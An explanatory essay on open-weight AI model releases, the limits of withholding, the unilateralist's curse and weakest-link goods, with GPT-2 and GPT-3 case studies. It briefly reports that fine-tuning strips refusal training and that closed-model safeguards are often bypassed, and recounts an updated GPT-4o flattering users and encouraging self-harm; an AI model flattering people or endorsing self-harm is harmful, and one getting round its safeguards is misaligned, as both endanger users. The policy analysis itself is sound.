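# Open-weight AI releases and the restraint of other developers

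## Open weights, withheld models and why a release cannot be undone

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale, citing extraordinary risks to cybersecurity, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In August the Chinese company Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, which also has advanced cybersecurity skills, as the same outlet reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Whether Anthropic's caution still protected anyone after that depends on how the two models compare, what a company hands over when it publishes a model, and what it can still do about that model afterwards.

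### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with nearly random values, has the model predict the next piece of a text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Further training then gets the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, usually to suit it to a particular task, and takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

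The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Going by the figures in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights and takes up about 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight.

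Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service, if at all. There are several degrees of access between fully withheld models and open-weight ones. Bengio and colleagues list most of them, but their list lacks the kind Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, which it offered as a gated research preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

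| Access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Vetted partners | Selected organisations can send requests | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Public application | Anyone can use the model through a website or app | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Programming interface | Customers can connect their own software to the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
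| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Customers can also adapt the model, on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can run and modify the model on their own machines | Llama 4 (Meta), R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, training data and code | Anyone can also study the training and try to repeat it | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The important change for safety comes when a developer makes a model's weights downloadable. Until then, the developer controls access to the model and can change its mind about who gets it. It can also offer closely related models on different terms. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic put a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At the same time, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders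 and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards lifted.

A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its method, meaning the training procedure, data and code. Most releasers, the developers that publish what others withhold, keep at least part of the method private. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) accordingly reserves the term "open source" for models released with training data and code as well as weights.

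Publishing a model's weights helps different people than publishing a method does. Weights immediately give anyone with suitable hardware the abilities of that one model. A method is of little use to somebody without chips, data and engineers, but a rival laboratory that has them can apply it to its own models, some of which may be stronger than the publisher's. A method comes without safeguards, so each developer that adopts it decides what protections to build. A capability can also spread without any publication, through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

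### Which safeguards survive

A request to a closed model usually passes through several layers of protection. The developer may check who the customer is. A filter screens the request, the model itself may refuse, another filter screens the answer, and staff or software monitor traffic for misuse and close accounts. Only the refusal is built into the weights. The developer runs the other protections on computers it controls, so they don't cover someone running a downloaded copy on their own hardware. A developer can release filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch them off.

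The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the model. Further training can undo refusal training, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough of it will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them burdensome. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, since users cannot easily draw out knowledge the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that such filtering resists harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful ability. Casper and colleagues report successes in reducing models' knowledge of risky biology, but also one failed attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They regard cybersecurity as an open question, because the knowledge attackers use is so hard to separate from the knowledge defenders need. This uncertainty matters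 because cybersecurity was Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

A safety test on a model as shipped covers only part of the risk from an open-weight release. Meta added extra safety training to Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, because the weights would be open, and reported strong safeguards across the categories it measured (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Tests on copies that testers have deliberately modified are more informative. OpenAI tested modified versions of gpt-oss before release and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability, a result cited by Bengio and colleagues.

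Closed models are not secure either. Bengio and colleagues found that people who try to bypass the safeguards of closed services still succeed at a high rate. A thief who copied the weights would escape those safeguards altogether, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. Many users of open-weight models rent them from hosting companies, which can monitor traffic and block customers much as closed developers do. But a customer blocked by one host can go to another or buy the hardware to run the model.

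### No recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reached more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have stopped them from using the old one.

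Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users with bad intentions. But a determined user needs only one surviving copy, on another site or somebody's disk. Products that other companies have built on the model keep its flaws until those companies choose to update them.

Withholding a model by mistake is therefore easier to correct than releasing one by mistake. A developer that decides it was too cautious can publish the weights the next day, though it will have lost the benefits of releasing them earlier. It cannot recall weights it has already published. In a staged release, a developer gives access to more people or releases larger models in steps, and checks the results between them. This helps only because some of the testing happens earlier, and the last step is still as irreversible as it would be without the others.

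### What open weights are good for

The loss of central control that worries cautious people is also most of what users want from open weights. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Solaiman and colleagues add that a local copy stays the same, whereas the model behind a hosted service can change without notice. Government action can also disrupt access to hosted models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. One day after the government acted, Z.ai released the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and a later order of that kind could not take them away from anyone who had saved them.

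Users can also adapt an open-weight model for uses too small to interest a large company. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Mozilla's examples, which cover open AI more broadly, include speech models for te reo Māori, which a New Zealand broadcaster is building under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Another example is a model that diagnoses cassava disease and is small enough to run on an East African farmer's phone without a signal.

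An open model can be cheaper to use than a closed one, but running a large model oneself requires expensive hardware. In September 2026 Mozilla calculated that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on a general index of ability. Solaiman and colleagues put the processors for Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more in early 2025, before the cost of servers. Hardware is improving, and Meta says that Muse Spark Open, with twice as many weights as that Llama model, runs on two very well-equipped desktop computers. Still, in Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and infrastructure cost was the most common complaint.

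Open weights let outside researchers look inside a model and change it, which no hosted service fully allows. Casper and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on the dangers, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. More people examining a model may also find more flaws, although Bengio and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

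Open weights also promote competition. By Mozilla's figures, DeepSeek overtook Google in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Google had led for 51 weeks. It is hard to overcharge customers who can take the same model to a different host, and companies that could never afford to train a leading model can build on someone else's. Casper and colleagues count this spread of power among the main benefits of openness.

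These benefits are large, and for most models the drawbacks are small. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The serious disagreement is about the most capable models, where a developer has some reason to think that a few of the people who download the model could do great harm with it.

### Why developers withhold

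Safety is only one reason to withhold a model. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may not want to give it to competitors. The law can also force a developer to withhold a model, as the American restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. A developer may keep a model out of public service because it can't afford enough computers to run it for everyone, but this is a poor explanation for withholding weights, since people who download them pay for their own hardware.

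Restraint here means a developer's choice, made at least partly for safety, not to release something it could release. A company that keeps a model secret purely for profit may protect the public just as well while the model stays secret, but it has given up nothing for safety, and a rival's release costs it sales. The harder case is a company that gives up revenue or influence to protect people and then finds that someone else has supplied what it withheld.

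Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, and companies have a strong incentive to cite the most creditable one. The motives can also be mixed, as at Meta, which released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 while withholding a stronger model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. If the security reason is sincere, withholding Muse Wonder counts as restraint. But "performance" is vague and could include keeping a commercial lead.

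### Who releases and who withholds

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it 93 days behind the closed frontier. The other main Chinese companies releasing open weights are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the leading European one is Mistral. In the United States, Kitson noted that Meta returned to open weights in August with a 30-billion-parameter model called Glimmer. Meta followed it in October with the much larger Muse Spark Open. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which beat Muse Spark Open on nearly all the tests Amazon published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed. Some companies do both, since OpenAI has published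 the weights of gpt-oss and Meta releases one model while withholding another.

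## The unilateralist's curse and the weakest link

Any of these companies can publish a model without asking the others. Suppose they all want what is best for the public and differ only in how much harm they expect from a particular release. The company that expects the least harm will publish, and the others' caution then protects few people or none. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act for all, the act happens too often because the most optimistic agent decides.

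One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin reportedly thought a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. This becomes more likely as the number of bidders grows. A bidder who overpays loses their own money, whereas a mistaken release harms everyone.

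### How the curse grows with numbers

In the formal model, any of N agents can carry out an initiative alone. The initiative's true value to the common good, V*, is the same whoever acts. Each agent has only an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low.

Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is below zero. An agent refrains as long as its error is smaller than −V*, the overestimate that would make the harm look like a benefit. Call the probability of this F(−V*). All N agents refrain with probability F(−V*)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

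P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the initiative is the release of an AI model with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical error in estimating it. A single developer releases the model by mistake 16 per cent of the time. If several equally careful developers can release it, the chance that at least one does so is just under 50 per cent with four developers, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

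Extra developers help when a release is good. If the true value is +1, a single developer wrongly withholds the model 16 per cent of the time. With ten developers, the model is withheld only if all ten make that mistake, which happens about once in a hundred million cases. The curse is mild when the harm is obvious. If the true value is −3, a single developer releases the model about 0.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten does so 1.3 per cent of the time. The curse is worst for releases that sensible people could disagree about.

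### What the cautious and the optimistic could do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, an agent who faces the unilateralist's curse and is acting for the common good should make itself less likely to act alone, to the point where, if everyone did the same, the group would on average act neither too often nor too rarely.

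The developers could share their evidence and discuss it. If five developers averaged their independent estimates of the harmful release's value, the average would be above zero only about 1 per cent of the time. But evidence about a dangerous capability may itself be dangerous to share, and developers may not know who else has a comparable model. People also often disagree even when they have the same facts.

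An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, as a shrewd bidder does by bidding below its own estimate. A developer's decision to release changes the outcome only if all the others have decided to withhold. The developer should therefore estimate the release's value assuming that every other developer looked at its own evidence and thought the release a bad idea. This estimate will be lower than its first, and lower still if there are many other developers.

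In practice this means raising the threshold for release. To bring ten developers back to the 16 per cent risk that one developer poses, each should release only if its estimate exceeds about +1.12. There would still be a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of the ten publishes a release worth +1. But developers need to know roughly how many of them could release the model. A developer that used the same threshold when nobody else could release would publish the good model only 45 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate the best threshold for a more general case, in which the true values of initiatives vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

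Few people calculate like this, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents could keep their own opinions but defer to others when they act. They could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though nobody is likely to adopt that rule. As a real example, they cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

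With five developers and independent errors, the remedies compare as follows if everyone complies.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release (−1) happens | Chance that a good release (+1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each releases if its own estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each releases if its own estimate is above +0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
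| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |

The difficulty is getting developers to comply. If nine of ten developers use the threshold of +1.12 and one still releases whenever its estimate is above zero, the chance of the harmful release is 28 per cent. If five of the ten ignore the higher threshold, the chance rises to 61 per cent.

Holding a vote also requires deciding who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the initiative was a bad idea. In AI, that would exclude anyone who, for safety reasons, declined to build powerful models, as well as the public, who would live with the result. But a party that intends to go ahead whatever the outcome has a weak claim to a vote.

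The 2013 working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) raises a further objection, that the principle could help already powerful groups act together. Its example is a criminal cartel, which society would prefer to see fall apart. Critics of closed AI could object similarly to a few large companies agreeing not to release the weights of their best models.

### Restraint as a weakest-link good

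Another example from Bostrom and colleagues fits their model less well. By the late 1970s, reportedly only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite. This does not look like a random error about a value on which everyone agreed. The staff objected to the secrecy, and the governments presumably wanted national advantage as well as the common good.

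Economists describe such cases more generally. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each islander builds a dyke along part of the coast. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, by Brooks, retells the story. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, it does not matter how little the others did. Ordinary public goods depend on the sum of contributions, and the Richmond Fed gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example.

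If several developers have equally dangerous models, their restraint is a weakest-link good. If nine withhold their models and a tenth releases its own, anyone can still download the capability. The best model available to the public is a best-shot good for the same reason, since it depends on the one developer that releases most. People who think openness is beneficial and people who think it is dangerous can therefore agree that the most open developer determines what the public can get.

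Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how much effort each party will contribute. Party i gains a value v_i if the system holds and pays a cost c_i for each unit of effort, so the effort it would choose for itself rises with the ratio v_i/c_i. Because protection depends on the lowest contribution, any effort above it is wasted. In equilibrium, where no party gains by changing its effort alone, all parties therefore contribute the same amount. That amount can be anything from zero up to the level preferred by the party with the lowest ratio, which gains least from protection relative to its cost.

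This can happen without anyone making a mistake. For an AI developer, the cost of withholding a model's weights includes lost revenue and influence, and the value depends on how much the developer cares about the people at risk. A company may have a low ratio of value to cost because it badly needs customers. It may also see little value in the protection because it thinks concentrated control over AI is a worse danger than misuse. Varian finds that when costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very high cost. The unilateralist's curse also gets worse as the number of parties grows, but the cause is errors rather than differences in cost.

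The unilateralist's curse is the special case in which the parties share an aim and disagree only because of errors in judgment. Whether they share an aim affects which remedies can work. A developer that has made an honest mistake should reconsider when it learns that nine others disagree, but one with a different aim could still release even if it accepted everything the others believe about the risk.

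Weakest-link goods are in one respect easier to supply than other public goods. In a two-player version that Brooks reproduces, each player gains 2 if both contribute and gives up 1 by contributing. If one player contributes, the other does better by contributing too, because holding back would forfeit its own protection. But when contributing means withholding a model, a company that releases its model while its rivals withhold theirs may also win their users. Suppose this raises the sacrifice from withholding to 3 for one of the two companies. That company will release its model regardless of what the other does, and the other then has no reason to withhold, because withholding alone protects no one. Perhaps this temptation is why Barrett's book on global public goods covers mutual restraint and weakest links in separate chapters.

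Companies may also not know what withholding costs their rivals. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied weakest-link goods when each contributor knows only its own costs. They found several possible equilibria, and even the best was inefficient.

The dyke comparison has limits. Brooks points out that an islander could build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. On Brooks's square island with two residents, this means building along three sides instead of two. Owners of computer systems can similarly protect themselves by repairing their own software before a dangerous model becomes public. Those who can't afford to, or who don't know that they need to, still depend on the least cautious developer.

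Restraint may still delay access to a capability even if it is sure to fail eventually. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assigns an average yearly rate to each route by which someone might obtain a withheld capability, such as theft, distillation or a rival's release, and adds the rates together. On that approach, if each of ten developers would release a comparable model once in ten years on average, the expected wait for the first release is one year. Each extra developer shortens the wait but does not reduce it to zero. Commey adds that the delay may benefit well-funded attackers more than ordinary defenders, because the attackers may find substitutes faster.

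### How well AI developers fit the assumptions

The curse depends on how many developers have a comparable model at the same time. The first to reach a new capability is alone, so there is no curse yet. Others then catch up, and the group keeps growing as long as nobody releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of developers making open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones. Few of them can afford to train a leading model, but in the example above, four developers were enough for roughly even odds of a harmful release.

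Developers' errors are surely not independent, because developers read much of the same research and use many of the same tests. If their errors were perfectly correlated, ten developers would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of the harmful release would stay at 16 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 54 per cent, roughly what four or five independent developers would produce. Assuming independence therefore overstates the curse. It also overstates the value of voting and pooling, which can't correct an error that all ten developers make because they rely on the same misleading test.

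In the model, all developers are also equally good judges. A developer whose poor testing made its errors twice as large would publish the harmful release 31 per cent of the time instead of 16. A company with money at stake may also be biased towards release. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues treat such optimism as a separate problem from the curse, because it can lead even a lone agent to act wrongly. Higher thresholds for release would help, but only if the company admits to the bias.

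The least realistic assumption is that developers share an aim. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists strategic reasons for open releases alongside ideals such as open science, and links the French developer Mistral's commitment to such releases with France's wish for sovereignty in AI. People also disagree about values. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns of "digital feudalism" if the most capable models stay behind paywalls. Someone who holds that view might judge a release to be good while agreeing with a cautious developer about every risk.

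A developer that has committed to openness in advance does not fit the model, since it will release its models regardless of its estimate. If one such developer has a dangerous model, it will release that model however careful the others are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against such commitments for models that could help create weapons of mass destruction, and calls for testing and independent risk evaluation before any release.

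Developers can see what others do before they decide, which can encourage either restraint or release. The simple model of the unilateralist's curse instead assumes that they decide simultaneously and in secret. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof 2019) reports that the researchers behind a similar model, GROVER, withheld its large version partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but then decided not to. AI21 Labs, however, justified releasing a model by saying that others of the same size were already public.

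Well-meaning developers should benefit from seeing each other's decisions. If nine others have had a comparable model for months without publishing it, the tenth can infer that they probably think release is unwise. That inference is weaker if the nine may have held back to protect their profits. In Varian's weakest-link game, when the parties move in turn and can see earlier choices, only the equilibrium with the most protection remains, but it still provides only as much protection as the least willing party wants.

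The assumption that a release has the same value whoever makes it also needs care, because two developers may publish models of different strength with different safeguards. A release's value can depend on what other models can already do, and a later release may add little to what is already public. A commentator in AI Frontiers says, for example, that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.

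### Institutions and vetoes

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the argument but doubted that it matters in most of life. Most cities could afford to pump sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, but none is likely to do so over the whole world's objections, because countries settle such matters by negotiation. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such problems. Society often benefits from individual overconfidence, as it does with entrepreneurs.

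Armstrong made exceptions for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of extreme harm, and placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all of these categories. Open-weight models seem to confirm this. Published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a drug that passes one stage of testing still faces others. There is also little data on extreme risks, so estimates of them vary widely. When the standard deviation of errors was 1, the chance that at least one of ten developers would publish a release worth −3 was 1.3 per cent. If the standard deviation is 3, the chance rises back to 82 per cent.

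Institutions that step in can create the opposite problem. If an initiative needs everyone's consent, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic judgment. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. The arithmetic is the same with the signs reversed. If five developers can each veto a release worth +1, at least one will wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time. With ten developers, this rises to 82 per cent.

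Requiring unanimous agreement before anyone releases a model would prevent many harmful releases but also block many good ones. A similar problem can arise inside a company if its legal, security and safety teams must each approve a release. Many companies could then be too slow to publish even while the industry as a whole is too quick. A company can enforce its internal vetoes, but a veto shared among companies does not bind a developer that never agreed to it.

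## When does a release cancel another developer's restraint? GPT-2, GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion

A developer that has agreed to nothing can publish what all the others withhold. That alone doesn't show that the others' restraint has stopped protecting anyone, or that the release was a mistake. The full argument against a release has four premises:

1. One release is enough to supply everyone, for good.
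2. Others who could have released something comparable were holding back, at least partly for safety.
3. The release gave people a capability they could not otherwise get, then or soon afterwards.
4. The release did more harm than good, and the releaser misjudged this.

If the first three premises are true, the release cancelled the other developers' restraint. This fits the weakest-link pattern whether or not the release did good. The unilateralist's curse also requires the fourth premise, because the curse is a claim about mistakes.

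Whether a release gives everyone permanent access to a model depends on whether people can download the weights without approval, whether copies survive if the publisher removes the originals, and what hardware the model needs. A developer's motives for withholding a model are harder to establish, but its statements before the release and its actions afterward help. A developer that withheld a model only to keep it from the public has little reason to continue once the public has an equivalent, while one that was also protecting its revenue still has a reason.

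Judging what a release added requires test scores for the best model people could already get and an estimate of when the next comparable model would have appeared. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* describes the same difficulty for a cautious developer, who must identify an ability that is both risky and not already widely available to justify withholding a model. Supporting the fourth premise requires evidence of harm traced to the model, a fair account of the benefits, and a record of what the releaser could have known. A lack of traced harm is only weak evidence of safety, because people can misuse a downloaded model unobserved.

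### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on text from eight million web pages. It could write a coherent page on a familiar subject about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a version with 117 million weights. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the full model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the delay would give people time to discuss the risks. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August.

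Critics doubted that there was much to withhold. On one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity only from 18.3 to 17.5 (perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better). But on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it lowered the record from 99 to 8.6. Shevlane concludes that the methods were familiar but the quality of the writing was new, which made GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for staged release.

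By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Some of this restraint had little to do with fear of the model. Rowan Zellers, who led the GROVER project, told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers then could not study how to detect their output. His team held back its largest version partly to avoid upsetting colleagues, but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching for their names online. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

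Connor Leahy decided not to publish a replication for a different reason. Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, had spent about 200 hours on the project and used free computing from Google worth roughly $43,000. Leahy estimated that OpenAI's published code supplied 80 per cent of what was needed. In June Leahy announced a plan to release the model on 1 July and invited people to argue against it. OpenAI staff explained the risks of misuse in an hour-long call, which weakened Leahy's confidence but did not change the plan.

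Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that researchers would one day build something dangerous and needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns by then. Leahy agreed and withheld the model. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post about the episode, praised this as a way of avoiding the unilateralist's curse. The decision was close to what the principle of conformity requires, since Leahy still stood by most of the original case for release but declined to act on it alone.

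However, Leahy gave up little by not publishing the copy. It turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, so it would have given spammers nothing new. In an *Addendum*, Leahy admitted several beginner's mistakes in testing it. The episode is evidence that argument can change a releaser's mind, but it doesn't show whether it would work on somebody with a strong model and money at stake.

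In August, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published a model the size of the full GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. According to Shevlane, the students had used about $500,000 worth of free Google computing, most of it on versions no better than their first. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

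In September Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen style or subject. The GROVER team then released its largest model, explaining that several similar ones were already public. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November. It said it was following its original plan, but an employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. One would expect that spread to matter if safety, or at least the appearance of it, had been OpenAI's main reason for withholding GPT-2.

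Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months. Google could perhaps have extended the delay, because the seemingly independent replication projects Shevlane describes, including GROVER and CTRL, all trained on its cloud computers. Google was giving away time on them to show off its own chips.

The Brown release cancelled only the last stage of OpenAI's plan. OpenAI had already published a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights when the students put their copy of the full model online, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. The students' copy generally scored between OpenAI's two versions, which differed little. When Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found each version's writing, the 774-million version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full one 6.91.

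After nine months of staged release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of the misuse it feared, although it acknowledged that it could not see everything. Its worries had some basis, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019. Clark compares predicting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

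### GPT-3

The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. From June 2020, OpenAI let approved customers send requests to the model through a programming interface, instead of releasing the weights in stages. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons, of which only the third concerns safety: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off users who misused it.

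A year after deciding not to publish the GPT-2 copy, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build and publish a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had withheld. Biderman, also of EleutherAI, later told the US Senate that the founders believed withholding GPT-3 had stifled research into the limitations and biases of such models.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that just scaling up a known design would work. Well-funded groups were already building their own versions. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors would cause nearly all the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. But it accepted that some models should stay private, and said it would not release one of unprecedented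 size.

The public had to wait much longer for an equivalent than this argument might suggest.

| Model | Published | Months after GPT-3's service opened | Weights | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | June 2021 | 12 | 6 billion | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | February 2022 | 20 | 20 billion | Anyone |
| OPT (Meta), smaller versions | May 2022 | 23 | Up to 66 billion | Anyone |
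| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | Researchers on request |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 25 | 176 billion | Anyone who accepted the licence |

When GPT-J appeared, Leahy told VentureBeat that it was probably the best open-source model of its kind by a wide margin (*EleutherAI claims new NLP model approaches GPT-3-level performance*). But it was most comparable to one of the smaller GPT-3 models. OpenAI did not confirm their sizes, but *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) estimates that the second largest, Curie, had 6.7 billion weights. The largest GPT-3 model had about 29 times as many weights as GPT-J.

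OPT-175B came much closer to GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of sixteen standard tasks and did worse on three. Training it took 992 high-end processors, well beyond the means of a few volunteers. In the summer of 2022 it was the closest match for GPT-3 in the table, but it was available only on request. BLOOM, also out by that summer, was the first model of GPT-3's size in the table that anyone could download, but it was weaker. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) found that BLOOM performed worse than the pattern among most older models would predict, perhaps because so much of its training data was in languages other than English.

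OpenAI had meanwhile built newer models. In late 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* compared 30 models and found that closed and limited-access ones still led consistently, although OPT, BLOOM and a Chinese model called GLM had greatly narrowed the gap. On a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's best model scored 52 per cent, and no other developer's model scored above 16. OpenAI had published GPT-2 within months of the first copies, but it kept GPT-3 available only through its own service after OPT and BLOOM appeared. GPT-3 was still earning money, so this fits the view that its secrecy was partly commercial.

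EleutherAI could still be right about the most dangerous actors, because a government or large company did not need to wait for BLOOM. The two-year delay applied to people who could download a large model but not train one. By early 2022, anyone in a supported country could sign up for GPT-3 without a waiting list, so a downloaded model mainly offered such people freedom from OpenAI's supervision.

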